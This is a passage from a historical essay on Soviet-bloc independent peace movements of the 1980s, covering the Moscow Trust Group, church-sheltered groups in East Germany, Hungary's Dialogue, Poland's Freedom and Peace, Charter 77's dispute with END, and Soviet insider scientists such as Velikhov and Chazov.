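The case against Medvedkova grew out of Radzinsky's trial on 13 October 1983. Ten members had begun a hunger strike in protest, and several of them tried to reach the courthouse. Plainclothes men seized Medvedkova and three others, drove them around Moscow in a van and locked them in a police dormitory until the trial was over. Eight weeks later a prosecutor charged her with beating a policeman, which carried up to three years in a camp. She said she had not had "a moment of conflict" with the police. The group's own account does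 describe the four shouting and making the men carry them into the building, but it mentions no blow by any of them. In March 1984 the court convicted her and suspended the sentence.

The authorities also used exit visas to break up the group. They let Ostrovsky leave in July 1982, though his mother-in-law still withheld the consent they had previously demanded. The same month they promised the Fleishgakkers a visa and took the fee, but did not issue the visa. Three KGB men at the visa office offered another refusenik, Anatoly Vasilevsky, a favourable decision if he removed his signature from the appeal, and he refused. Batovrin was abroad by the autumn of 1983. The Fleishgakkers left in November 1984, after the authorities had "strongly suggested" it, and the group lost the flat where it held its weekly anti-nuclear seminars. A month earlier police had seized a younger member, Nikolai Khramov,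 on the street and put him on a plane to a military base in the Far East, although he had an exemption for poor eyesight.

### How many people it spoke for

By October 1982 there were tiny groups in Leningrad, Odessa and Novosibirsk as well as Moscow. Seven people signed the Odessa group's statement, which proposed to declare the Black Sea "a sea of trust" and to make Odessa and Maryland nuclear-free. In Novosibirsk one physicist signed the first statement, whose proposals included joint research into UFO sightings. Seven people signed the second a year later. The archive entry *Group "Trust" ("Movement for the establishment of trust between East and West")* also lists later branches in Kuibyshev (now Samara), Lvov and Riga.

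The members gave out many figures for their support, and these do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1982 | 38 | Signatures on the appeal |
| 4 July 1982 | 170 | Signatures on the appeal |
| 20 July 1982 | 100 | Names on a list of all signatories that the KGB confiscated |
| Late July 1982 | 300 | Signatures, mostly from students, according to members who met Grunberg |
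| October 1982 | About 1,000 | People in various cities who had expressed support or sent proposals |
| January 1983 | 900 | Signatures when the group stopped counting |
| November 1983 | 2,000 | People active in the independent peace movement |

The last figure comes from Batovrin and Ostrovsky, as reported in *Independent peace movement* (1983), an item in the Canadian monthly The Peace Calendar. Both had left the Soviet Union, Ostrovsky more than a year earlier, and were trying to win support abroad. The group had no membership list that anyone could check. "The Trust Group is not an organization, but rather a state of mind," three members wrote in September 1983. The 1982 counts are also hard to reconcile, since a complete list of signatories should not have shrunk from 170 names to 100 in two weeks.

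The 2,000 probably included people who had only signed something or come to a seminar. The number who regularly took risks was much smaller. Sixteen people signed a letter in July 1982, ten joined the hunger strike in October 1983, and nine signed a statement that December. There may have been more by the summer of 1984, when the group planned a week-long peace march through the Moscow suburbs. It reported that about 400 people wanted to take part. The police arrested 36 organizers in a courtyard before the march, and nearly 50 people at a seminar five days later.

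When an interviewer asked Batovrin why the Trust Group was so small, he asked how many supporters the Soviet Peace Committee would have if its chairman were in a psychiatric hospital and its vice-president in prison. He guessed about 15. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the group's size as proof of indifference, but it doesn't show that people would have agreed with the group if they had been free to join. Only 15 timber workers signed Shatravka's paper, and they are some of the better evidence that the appeal could attract people outside educated Moscow.

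### Western campaigners and the question of meeting the group

In July 1982 the group asked Western peace organizations for messages and visits, expecting them to provide some protection. The first big opportunity was the Scandinavian women's march. One of its initiators, the Norwegian sociologist Eva Nordland, asked the Soviet hosts for a meeting with the group, and they said it might be possible. But the Committee's organizing secretary, Grigory Lokshyn, told the marchers that the group's members were drunks and provocateurs working for the CIA. The women were tired, short of time and anxious to stay neutral on everything except nuclear weapons, so they decided not to pursue the meeting.

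Grunberg was the only marcher who went, along with Stead and a Dutch journalist. Five members of the group met them in a flat with ten KGB men outside, and gave them a declaration to the marchers which said it was "not enough to meet on the streets". The members were disappointed that the other marchers had not come, but understood that it was difficult. Stead told the Committee about the visit. The rest of the march was tense, with guards on the station platforms and long luggage searches, and some of the Scandinavians thought the visit had caused the change. Stead still considered it a mistake for the marchers not to have met the group. But they had something to lose by meeting it, since they depended on the Committee for their chance to talk to Soviet people at all.

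In London, END was suspicious at first. The news had come through the Western press, sometimes from sources hostile to the peace movement, and END wondered whether Cold War propagandists were using a few refuseniks to embarrass Moscow and distract attention from the march. It changed its mind because a new unofficial group could make itself known only through foreign reporters, and because the Soviet authorities had created the scandal themselves by harassing the group. On 29 June END's London group wrote to Brezhnev asking him to let the Moscow group register. Zhukov replied that there was only a "tiny group of eleven people", none of whom he knew, and that it had never asked to register. The members said that on the day they announced themselves, they had written to the city council asking to register.

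CND supported END's complaint about the July arrests and compared it with its own protest over the arrest of peace campaigners in Turkey, a NATO member. American groups including the War Resisters League and SANE, an anti-nuclear organization, appealed to Brezhnev to free Batovrin and made clear that they also opposed Reagan's arms policies. Signing a protest in London or New York was easy, but Westerners who visited the members in Moscow could lose access to Soviet officials. Reitman complained in 1983 that Western scientists in the peace movement avoided the group for fear of harming it, which he thought did "no credit to their scientific insight".

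In May 1983 a delegation from Women for Life on Earth, the British group whose march had led to the Greenham Common camp, avoided choosing between the Trust Group and the Soviet Peace Committee by taking Medvedkova to a meeting with the Committee. After that the Committee could hardly claim, as Zhukov had, that it did not know the Trust Group's members. The same month the authorities refused an exit visa to Maria Fleishgakker, Vladimir's wife, whom END's supporters had invited to speak at their West Berlin convention. The Trust Group had to send a letter in her place.

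When the prosecutor charged Medvedkova that winter, her colleagues listed the visit among the reasons the state wanted to punish her, though they had no proof and the charge concerned a different event. They did not conclude that foreigners should stay away. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Western countries began suspending flights to Moscow, the group urged Western peace campaigners to come at once. It reported meeting some of them almost every day that month. Canadian visitors sat in on a seminar about converting arms factories to civilian production and were pleased to find that people in the Soviet Union shared their ideas.

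### Refuseniks and propaganda

The Soviet authorities said the members were just Jews who wanted to leave, and some Western correspondents in Moscow also suspected that the group was a quick route to an exit visa. These claims had some basis. Ostrovsky said that about half the founders were refuseniks. Derek Diamond, a British geographer who saw Medvedkov in June 1982, had the impression that "he just wanted out", although Medvedkov had also told him that the Soviet Union was rearming too heavily. Another British colleague spent two long evenings with Medvedkov that month without hearing about a peace campaign.

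Reitman answered the accusation more frankly than anyone. Asked whether the members were refuseniks who would forget about peace once they had crossed the border, he said, "In part, yes." Emigration had been his first aim when he joined and peace his second, and he admitted he would never have dared to join if he had still had a career to protect. Most refuseniks had already lost their jobs, so they had less to fear. But he said the order soon changed, and in August 1982 he asked the visa office to postpone his application until he had finished his research on peace. Rozenoer withdrew his own application.

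The KGB offered Vasilevsky and others visas in exchange for silence, and their responses are a better test of the members' motives than anything they said. If they had only wanted to emigrate, they should have accepted. Several refused, and by Ostrovsky's account Batovrin did so while he was in the psychiatric hospital. Ostrovsky emigrated after his friends persuaded him that he would be more useful abroad, and he campaigned for them there. The group was less representative, however, because so many members were refuseniks. People who had applied to leave the country were unusual, and their opinions are weak evidence of what neighbours who intended to stay believed. The group knew this and appealed for signatures from people with no plans to emigrate.

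The other accusation was that the group mainly served the West. KGB officers told members that Western governments used the appeal to discredit Soviet peace initiatives, and some Western campaigners worried about this too. The members sometimes made the accusation easier to believe. They told Stead how grateful they were for the attention of the Voice of America, the US government's radio station, and she found them strangely naive about the politics of the organizations they dealt with. The fullest collection of their papers came from an American government body.

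The members answered that the repression itself made the Soviet Union look insincere, and that the police could stop supplying this propaganda whenever they liked. Batovrin also complained that the Western press preferred to report what the KGB was doing to the group rather than what the group was doing. This left out the half of its message that was inconvenient for Washington. The members whose arrests embarrassed Moscow also opposed the MX missile and told END's convention that there was no place for new rockets in Europe "nor in any other place". A Western government could quote them against the Soviet Union only by leaving such statements out. Others used the group selectively, but that is not evidence that they controlled it.

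### The last years and arms decisions

The group continued to issue appeals until at least 1987, by which time Gorbachev had begun to relax controls on public life. Ekaterina Podoltseva led its Leningrad branch in 1988. Some members moved into other kinds of politics as these became possible. *Group "Trust" ("Movement for the establishment of trust between East and West")* records that in 1989 Khramov, whom the police had put on the plane five years earlier, joined the Transnational Radical Party and helped found a Radical Association for Peace and Freedom.

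There is very little evidence that the Trust Group affected any decision about weapons. When an interviewer asked about results in April 1983, Reitman pointed out that both governments were talking about trust more often, and that Zhukov had gone on television to encourage peace initiatives outside his Committee, including private petitions. Reitman said only that this was "perhaps" no coincidence. The group also noticed that Zhukov had called for a complete ban on nuclear tests three months after it did, but Soviet leaders had been proposing test bans since the 1950s, so he did not need to get the idea from Batovrin. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap the SS-20, Pershing II and land-based cruise missiles, but nothing connects that treaty with the group.

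The members had tried to reach people with influence. They wrote to Brezhnev, the Supreme Soviet, Pravda and the Peace Committee, and reported in November 1982 that no official institution had answered. In August 1983 ten of them with academic degrees wrote to Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who chaired a new official committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war, and asked to contribute their research to its meetings with Western campaigners. Velikhov, who later advised Gorbachev on arms control, did not reply. The members who still worked at the Academy of Sciences were ordered to leave Moscow immediately on business trips.

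## Independent peace groups in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary

The Moscow Trust Group met in its members' flats, and no powerful body at home would defend it. Independent campaigners in four other Soviet bloc countries had a little more protection, from a different source in each. The Canadian historian John Bacher (1985), in *The Independent Peace Movements in Eastern Europe*, judged that the leaders of such groups suffered more in the Soviet Union than in these four countries. Romania was harsher still, and no independent peace group appeared there.

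### East Germany and the Protestant churches

The Lutheran Church was the only major institution in East Germany that the state did not control. When the government introduced conscription in 1962, about 3,000 men refused to serve, and pressure from the church led the army to create noncombatant "construction units" for them in 1964. Men who served in these units stayed in touch, organised peace seminars and later became prominent in the independent peace movement.

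The state also unintentionally helped the independent peace groups. East Germans could watch the West German protests on West German television, and their own leaders praised the protesters. A US State Department intelligence report of May 1982, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) folder, concludes that the party had at first tolerated independent peace views because it thought they would make its campaign against NATO more convincing in West Germany. But the independent activists criticised both sides. In November 1981 a regional church synod passed a resolution that criticised American arms policy and also expressed hope for cuts in Soviet SS-20 missiles and Warsaw Pact tanks.

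On 25 January 1982 Rainer Eppelmann, an East Berlin pastor who worked with young people, and Robert Havemann, a well-known Marxist critic of the regime, launched the Berlin Appeal. They wanted all nuclear weapons and foreign troops removed from both German states, and a Europe free of nuclear weapons. In East Germany they wanted peace studies to replace military lessons in schools, a ban on war toys, and wider alternatives to military service. More than 2,000 people signed within a few weeks. The police arrested Eppelmann after the text appeared in West Germany, but quickly released him when the church intervened. The church in Berlin and Brandenburg nevertheless deplored the Appeal for painting a "distorted picture of those who bear political responsibility".

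The same tension was evident in Dresden on 13 February, the anniversary of the Allied bombing. About 5,000 young people came to a peace forum in one of the city's churches, where four church officials answered questions. The audience hissed and whistled at a bishop who opposed the Berlin Appeal. At 10:15 pm, the time the bombing had begun in 1945, many walked out with candles to the ruins of the Frauenkirche, another church half a mile away, and sang. Bacher puts their number at about 2,000 and the State Department report at 1,500. According to the report, this was the first unauthorised peace demonstration in East German history.

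Many of those in Dresden wore a cloth badge with the words "Swords into Ploughshares" and a picture of a statue that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations. The statue's Soviet origin made the badge awkward to forbid. On 22 March the state secretary for church affairs, Klaus Gysi, told church leaders that the government would now treat the badge as "the expression of a mentality hostile to the state". Pupils and apprentices who kept wearing it risked expulsion. The church expressed dismay but said it could not protect anyone who disobeyed. Some young people switched to blank patches, or to a Soviet postage stamp that showed the same statue.

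Gysi admitted to the American ambassador that party leaders, especially the hardliners, feared the movement could grow into an opposition like Solidarity. A sympathetic estimate put the activists at only 2,000 to 5,000, so the leaders presumably thought many more people agreed with the movement, though events in Poland had also made them nervous. The crackdown ended the marches but not the meetings in churches, and some 3,000 young people attended a peace workshop in East Berlin. In autumn 1984 the authorities began to jail the most active members or drive them to emigrate.

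### Hungary and the Dialogue group

The Hungarian church offered no such shelter. In 1981 Cardinal Lékai suspended a popular Budapest priest, László Kovács, for six months because of a sermon on nonviolence. The young people who founded the Dialogue group the next year tried instead to get the state to tolerate them. They were impatient with the official Hungarian Peace Council, which could not agree to hold a rally without asking the party first. But they invited its members to their first meeting, in a private home in June 1982, and after that they told the Council everything they did.

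In exchange for this openness, Dialogue avoided the most sensitive subjects. It did not ask Soviet troops to leave Hungary or call for public discussion of the arms budget. When a middle-aged man did urge the troops to leave, in front of the visiting E. P. Thompson, members shunned him, and many suspected he was a police provocateur. Bacher found only one important policy change that the group openly asked of the government, an alternative to military service. The Anti-Nuclear Campaign, a group of secondary school pupils, conceded more, agreeing after a police warning to protest only against American weapons.

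For about a year the approach brought results. The Council allowed Dialogue's representatives to sit on the platform when Mary Kaldor of END and the Dutch campaigner Mient Jan Faber spoke in its hall. In December 1982 the group had about fifty activists and a few hundred followers. In May 1983 it joined an official peace march, though without its own banners. Police photographed its members there with cameras hidden in handbags. One of the group's leaders told Thompson that some officials feared it because its semi-legal status let it reach a wide public, particularly in schools.

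In 1983 the Hungarian authorities stopped tolerating Dialogue. Employers and university departments gave members a "good talking to", and parents heard that their children's careers were at risk. In July the police cancelled an international summer camp that Dialogue had planned and expelled four Greenham Common women, whom the Hungarian press had been treating as heroes. The group then split. Some members formed a new organisation under the Peace Council and accepted its policies. Others started an underground paper and continued with small street actions, including one in which members dressed as Santa Claus and wearing roller skates appealed to Christmas shoppers.

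Bacher attributes the change partly to Soviet anger that Western campaigners had failed to stop NATO's missiles, but the first missiles did not arrive until November. Hungarian dissidents had a simpler explanation, since they had always thought it futile to ask the state for legal recognition. The events of 1983 support their view, although their own underground papers could not have reached the pupils Dialogue met.

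### Poland and the military oath

Poland had the strongest opposition in the bloc, but it was a difficult place to campaign for peace. Jacek Kuroń, one of Solidarity's leaders, told Faber that Poles "just become sick" when they hear a speech on peace beginning. He thought most Poles also considered Reagan's policies good for Poland. When KOS, an underground opposition group, started discussing peace in its journal, circulation fell sharply. After the journal condemned the American invasion of Grenada, some readers suspected that the secret police had forged the issue.

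Poland's Freedom and Peace movement grew out of support for Marek Adamkiewicz, who refused to take the conscripts' oath of loyalty to their country's alliance with the Soviet army. He was not a conscientious objector, since he was willing to serve in a Polish army, according to Feffer's *Challenging the Warsaw Pact from Within*. A military court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison on 18 December 1984, according to Chrzanowska-Pietrzak's *Ruch Wolność i Pokój*. The following March, thirteen university teachers and students went on hunger strike for him in a church near Warsaw. On 14 April 1985, his supporters read out the movement's founding declaration in a church in Kraków. Radio Kraków's *Dla prawdziwej idei pokoju o ruchu Wolność i Pokój 40 lat później* (2025) lists the movement's aims as human rights, full democracy and independence from the Soviet Union.

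Polish men had to do up to two years of military service. Davies's *Conscientious Objection and the Freedom and Peace Movement in Poland* notes that conscientious objectors had no legal status, although a 1967 law made some provision for alternative service. In the autumn of 1985, about 30 members of Freedom and Peace sent back their military registration cards. Jacek Czaputowicz, one of the movement's leaders, told Sojourners in *Intent on Democracy* that its three demands were alternative service, a new oath, and freedom for everyone convicted or arrested for refusing to serve. By September 1986, the movement claimed about 100 active supporters and had collected some 10,000 signatures on its petitions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Peace Activists Reported Still in Jail After Freeing of Polish Political Captives*.

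It won all three demands in 1988. Parliament agreed to remove the "fraternal alliance with the Soviet army" from the oath, as Reason reported in *Freedom and Peace Prevail*. In July it introduced civilian service and freed the men in prison. Czaputowicz (1989), in *Disarmament Campaigns*, wrote that 764 draftees applied within several months and the authorities approved 480. He called Poland the first socialist country to recognise conscientious objection. The censors had removed his article from a Catholic magazine the previous November.

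No other group in these four countries could point to such a clear change in policy. The government was also facing strikes in 1988, so the movement may not deserve all the credit. Its gains concerned conscription, and nothing suggests that it affected any decision about nuclear weapons.

### Czechoslovakia and the missiles of 1983

About 240 people founded Charter 77, a human rights campaign, in 1977 to hold the government to two international human rights agreements it had just ratified. Many were writers, academics and politicians whom the state had barred from public life after the Soviet invasion of 1968. No church or official body protected them. They relied on the state's signature on the agreements and on friends abroad who published their documents, which gave them little protection. According to Spencer's *A Talk With a Samizdat Writer*, signatories lost their professional jobs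 at once, and some went to prison for up to nine years. Even so, Charter 77 had more than 1,000 signatories within three years.

Two of its former spokespeople, Tomin and Kavan (1984), describe in *Chartre 77/END* how the weapons issue reached a wider public. The official media spent much of 1983 warning that nuclear weapons expose the countries that host them to attack. The warning was about American missiles in Western Europe, but that autumn it emerged that Czechoslovakia would get Soviet ones. On 5 November the party newspaper, Rudé právo, admitted receiving piles of anxious letters from readers. Hundreds of students drew small suns on protest posters to show they opposed the missiles.

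Petitions spread from young Catholics, apprentices and secondary school pupils in Brno to Prague and other towns. The police confiscated some signatures in house searches, and signatories came under pressure to withdraw their names or lose their jobs. One petition, which opposed nuclear weapons everywhere, including those in Czechoslovakia, still collected nearly 1,000 signatures in January 1984. Tomin and Kavan were not neutral, but the party's own newspaper confirmed the unease. This is much better evidence of public opposition to Soviet missiles than anything the Trust Group could offer.

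### Shelter, numbers and demands

| Country | Shelter | Numbers | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | Lutheran Church | 2,000 to 5,000 activists in 1982; about 5,000 people at the Dresden forum | No nuclear weapons or foreign troops in either German state; less military training in schools; wider alternatives to military service |
| Hungary | Tolerance from the official Peace Council, until 1983 | About 50 activists and a few hundred followers in 1982 | Legal recognition; alternative service |
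| Poland | Catholic churches and the networks of the wider opposition | About 100 active supporters and 10,000 petition signatures in 1986 | A new military oath; alternative service; freedom for those who refused to serve |
| Czechoslovakia | No institution; human rights agreements that the state had ratified | More than 1,000 signatories of Charter 77 by 1980; nearly 1,000 on one petition against missiles in 1984 | Respect for human rights; later, the withdrawal of both superpowers' troops |

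The figures mix activists, audiences and signatures, so they give only a rough idea of which movement was largest. They also depend heavily on how much protection each movement had from the police. The churches could fill a hall in Dresden because the police were reluctant to enter it, while a Czech student without that protection could do little more than draw on a poster.

Western campaigners would have recognised many of their own aims in the Berlin Appeal, but they had less in common with the Poles. Litwińska, in *Ruch Wolność i Pokój czyli jak bez broni rozbroić imperium zła*, describes the founding declaration of Freedom and Peace as an anti-communist manifesto and thinks its pacifism had little to do with the Western kind. Feffer stresses the movement's close ties with Western peace groups. They can both be right, since the groups could work together while wanting different things.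 Alternatives to military service came up in three of the four countries, probably because conscription affected young men directly and a government could change the rules without Moscow having to make a decision about missiles.

### The argument between Charter 77 and END

British campaigners who approached Charter 77 at the start of the 1980s met suspicion that Tomin and Kavan describe as close to hostility. Charter 77's first public answer, a declaration of 15 November 1981, was friendlier. Its spokespeople wrote that nobody could easily believe that a government was working for peace if it persecuted people for demanding their rights. But they also refused to regard those who sped up the arms race as defenders of human rights.

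In 1983 Charter 77 surprised END by urging Western campaigners to attend an official world peace assembly in Prague and raise human rights there. Some did, with disappointing results. A West Berlin delegate won a "storm of applause" for saying that anti-communists had injected the "so-called dissident issue" into the peace movement. Outside, on Wenceslas Square, police with truncheons attacked about 300 young people chanting "We want peace and freedom".

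END wrote to Charter 77 in March 1984 to express its support. It agreed that peace and democratic rights were inseparable, and credited Charter 77 with the view that governments which build up arms in the name of freedom only bring nuclear war closer. Charter 77's spokespeople telephoned their reply to London on 5 May. They said they had never held this view and that most of them found it biased and politically naive. They strongly opposed unilateral disarmament and unbalanced concessions, which they thought would make war more likely by tempting an aggressor. Some of them preferred the risks of standing firm to the consequences of appeasement. They added that Charter 77 was not a peace movement and could not become one.

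The view was close to the declaration of 1981, so END had not invented it. But different people had signed that text, and Charter 77 included socialists, Catholics and others who agreed on little except human rights, so a Western campaigner could find a sentence in its documents to support almost any position on missiles. The same letter welcomed the dialogue and expressed hope that it would lead to practical cooperation.

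The Poles complained that END had invited the official Polish peace committee, but not KOS, to its convention in Perugia, Italy, in July 1984. KOS opposed new missiles on both sides, while the official committee opposed only American ones. Some KOS members also feared that unilateral disarmament in the West would strengthen the Soviet Union and make war more likely. The organisers left 57 seats empty at Perugia for campaigners from Eastern Europe and Turkey whose governments had stopped them from coming. The official East European delegates walked out after a young woman described how East Germany had expelled her for her peace work.

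Tomin and Kavan did not think Western campaigners should have waited for partners in the East. Waiting would have made the campaigners less open to attack, but they would also have lost much of their impact.

### Havel on the word "peace"

The playwright Václav Havel, a founder of Charter 77, set out the Eastern side of the argument most fully in his April 1985 essay "An Anatomy of Reticence". Jan Kavan recalls in The Nation's *Remembering Vaclav Havel* that he helped distribute it at END's convention in Amsterdam that summer. *Václav Havel and the Czechoslovak Dissident Communist Regime's Thoughts on Western European...* (Szaniszló, 2024) goes through the essay part by part.

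Havel began by explaining why Czechoslovaks distrusted the word "peace", though they had nothing against peace itself. They had been carrying official peace placards for 37 years, and the word had come to mean accepting Soviet policy and condemning the West, so they saw it as part of a system of lies. People eagerly read and copied Charter 77's other documents, but those on peace interested nobody. State television made matters worse by showing Western marchers as people who longed for Soviet communism, and viewers who believed this thought the marchers deserved to try living under it.

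Havel accepted that Western campaigners, who opposed their own side's missiles, could reasonably expect Easterners to oppose the Soviet ones. But someone in Prague who disagreed with the government about defence took a far greater risk than someone in London, and became a dissident for life. People in Prague also had no say over much smaller local matters, so a petition about the future of Europe seemed pointless or even ridiculous. Havel told of two young Italian women who came to Prague to collect women's signatures for a manifesto on disarmament and human rights. He admired them, but only about five of the dissidents signed.

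People in Czechoslovakia also feared grand plans for a better world because they were living with the results of one. They remembered the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war. Havel thought there were better ways to resist violence than to imitate it, and he did not conclude that the West should match every Soviet missile. But he asked how an Eastern European could admire a peace movement that had not protested vigorously against the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

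Havel argued for putting human rights first. He thought that weapons were a symptom of the division of Europe, so a treaty that removed some of them would leave the cause of the danger in place. In his view, a state that ignores its own citizens gives no guarantee that it will respect other countries. If nobody at home can criticise or check the government, it can arm as it likes and lie about it. On this view, a campaign for free speech in Prague did more for peace than a campaign against any particular missile.

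The point about secrecy is strong, because an arms agreement achieves little if one side can hide what it builds. But the superpowers agreed on their 1987 missile treaty while Communist parties still ruled the whole bloc, so disarmament did not have to wait for democracy. Havel could have answered that the treaty left Europe divided and Soviet troops in Prague. His account of public indifference is less convincing, given the letters and petitions of 1983, when people who were tired of hearing about peace evidently still cared that missiles were coming to their own country.

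Western readers took the criticism fairly well. *A Czech View of the Western Peace Movement* (Wade, 1986), a review in a Canadian peace magazine, called the essay "must reading" and repeated its two main complaints, that the Western movement neglected human rights and said almost nothing about Afghanistan.

### From the Prague Appeal to a joint text

A month before Havel finished his essay, he and 23 other signatories of Charter 77 sent the Amsterdam convention a proposal, the Prague Appeal of 11 March 1985. The appeal (Charta 77, *Pražská výzva*, 1985) calls on NATO and the Warsaw Pact to start talks on dissolving their military organisations and removing all nuclear weapons based in Europe or aimed at it. Under the proposal, American and Soviet troops would leave their European allies' territory. The signatories also broke what they called a taboo by recognising the Germans' right to decide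 whether to unite their two states within the existing borders.

These demands were more radical than a ban on new missiles. Western campaigners would get the removal of nuclear weapons they wanted, and the Czechs and Slovaks would be rid of the Soviet army. Václav Benda, who had signed the blunt letter of May 1984, also signed this proposal. He could accept disarmament as long as both blocs took part and it came with political change. The proposal was based on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 governments had promised to cooperate on security and respect human rights. Campaigners on both sides could ask their own governments to keep that promise.

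In 1986 people from both halves of Europe used the same basis for a joint memorandum to the governments due to meet in Vienna that November. A draft survives in hejdanek.eu's *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords* (1986). The drafters asked for a complete ban on nuclear tests and on weapons in space, and they rejected the British and French claim to need their own nuclear weapons. They strongly opposed any idea that the West should "buy" détente by playing down human rights. They also wrote that even a total freeze on armaments would not remove the danger unless the superpowers cut their arsenals and the political conflict behind them eased.

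## Soviet scientists who argued for arms control from inside the state

Yevgeny Velikhov, who left the Trust Group's letter unanswered in August 1983, had the access to power that the group lacked. He was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran the country's magnetic fusion research, and had advised the government on nuclear arms since Brezhnev's time. He was an insider scientist, one who argues for restraint from a post inside state institutions and with the state's permission. The Chinese scientists who warn about AI hold similar posts, so his career is probably a better guide to their position than the Trust Group's history.

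### Velikhov's committee

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down missiles in flight, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. In May, scientists meeting in Moscow with the Academy's backing formed a Committee of Soviet Scientists against the nuclear threat, chaired by Velikhov.

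According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), the new committee soon wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington arms control group that von Hippel chaired, to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. In the late 1960s, American physicists had helped to persuade Soviet ones that such defences were easy to defeat and would only encourage both sides to build more missiles. The two governments then restricted missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Americans replied that they had not changed their minds, and in November a group of them went to Moscow.

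The committee existed partly because Western scientists wanted a less official partner. In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, which Spencer published, Velikhov said he had founded it because the Federation and another American group did not want to work with the Academy itself. But the Americans were still dealing with much the same people, since a vice president of the Academy chaired the committee and one of his deputies, Roald Sagdeev, directed the Academy's Space Research Institute.

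One of the committee's first two studies estimated how far smoke and dust from a nuclear war would cool the climate. Its results closely matched an American calculation, but this was weaker confirmation than it appeared because the Soviet team took its assumptions about blocked sunlight from the same 1982 paper that had inspired the American work.

The second study was about defences in space. In a summary included in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), the Soviet group put the cost of a single layer of orbiting weapons at about $400 billion and the cost of countermeasures at 1 or 2% of that. The group also calculated that if the United States built three layers of defence, each of which stopped 90% of the missiles that reached it, one missile in a thousand would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). An attack by 1,000 missiles with ten warheads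 each would therefore still land about ten warheads.

An American physicist could check this arithmetic without trusting the people who did it. The study was much less useful for learning what its authors thought of Soviet weapons. It praised Moscow's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and criticised only American programmes. Von Hippel noticed this at the time. In the same issue, he wrote that it was wrong to dismiss the committee as another propaganda vehicle, because its leaders were serious about arms control. But he pointed out that the Soviet Union had no equivalent of the American trade journals that describe new weapons, so both sides came to their meetings knowing far more about American weapons than Soviet ones. Their discussions tended to support Moscow's claim that it was only responding to Washington.

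Velikhov criticised Soviet weapons in private. He told Metta Spencer that he had helped to stop a Soviet plan for space-based interceptors in 1979, after his group "found all the holes in it". At the end of 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked him to chair a review of laser and beam weapons. His report was unfavourable and was still classified in 1997. Soviet Peace Committee officials had no comparable record of telling ministers that a Soviet weapon would not work.

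His American partners could not see any of this, and they did not know that he was advising Gorbachev until Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel says in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021). An observer in 1983 who judged the committee by its publications would have underestimated its influence.

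### What access to Gorbachev achieved

The first big decision was whether to copy SDI. Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian on the committee, had led a 1984 study that recommended an "asymmetric response" of cheap countermeasures instead of a matching Soviet system. Gorbachev adopted this view. In September 1985 he told Time magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years the government phased out most of its own similar programmes.

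Nuclear testing gave the insiders a chance to offer something foreigners could verify. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 30 July 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and one of its objections was that nobody could verify a test ban. In October Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might do it. On 28 May 1986 the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to place three seismic stations around each country's main test site. American researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

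Velikhov liked to tell this as a story about outwitting the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Many of its members disliked such one-sided openness, and when Gorbachev asked afterwards whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" In his 1997 version, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do, and Gorbachev neither approved the project nor stopped it. The party's records make him look less daring. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the day the first station went up, endorsed the project, appointed Velikhov to run the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to publicise it, with an interview in Pravda. That month, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, Velikhov said the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently.

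These scientists were not independent, but that hardly mattered for monitoring nuclear tests, because a seismometer records an explosion whatever its hosts intend. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives that were not just scientific, but that the experiments were valuable anyway. However, the Soviet military insisted that the monitors be switched off if Soviet testing resumed, as the journalist Hoffman (2010) describes in *The Glasnost tours*. The stations could therefore help confirm that the site was quiet, but could not measure a Soviet test.

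The American government was hardly more welcoming. By October all three stations in Kazakhstan were running, but US officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in Nevada. The NRDC's Thomas Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that officials refused because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government.

Velikhov's influence was limited, even with Gorbachev in power. The Pentagon had been claiming that lasers at Sary Shagan, a secret Soviet test range, could attack satellites. On 7 February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see for themselves that this was untrue. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would quickly realise how old the equipment was, and the party rejected the idea five days later. That September he did get permission to show American congressmen a radar near Krasnoyarsk, although a party official had already admitted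 in an internal memo that its location violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. Americans saw the Sary Shagan lasers in 1989, and when von Hippel's group showed pictures of them to American weapons experts, one called them "toys".

### Chazov and the physicians' movement

Yevgeny Chazov was even closer to the leadership than Velikhov. He was a deputy health minister, a member of the party's Central Committee and a heart specialist who had treated three Soviet heads of state. Wittner (2009) recounts in *Another Nobel Controversy* that Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who already knew Chazov professionally, approached him about building a movement of doctors against nuclear war. They became co-presidents of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which Soviet and American doctors founded in Geneva in 1980. By the end of 1985 it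 had 135,000 members in 41 countries.

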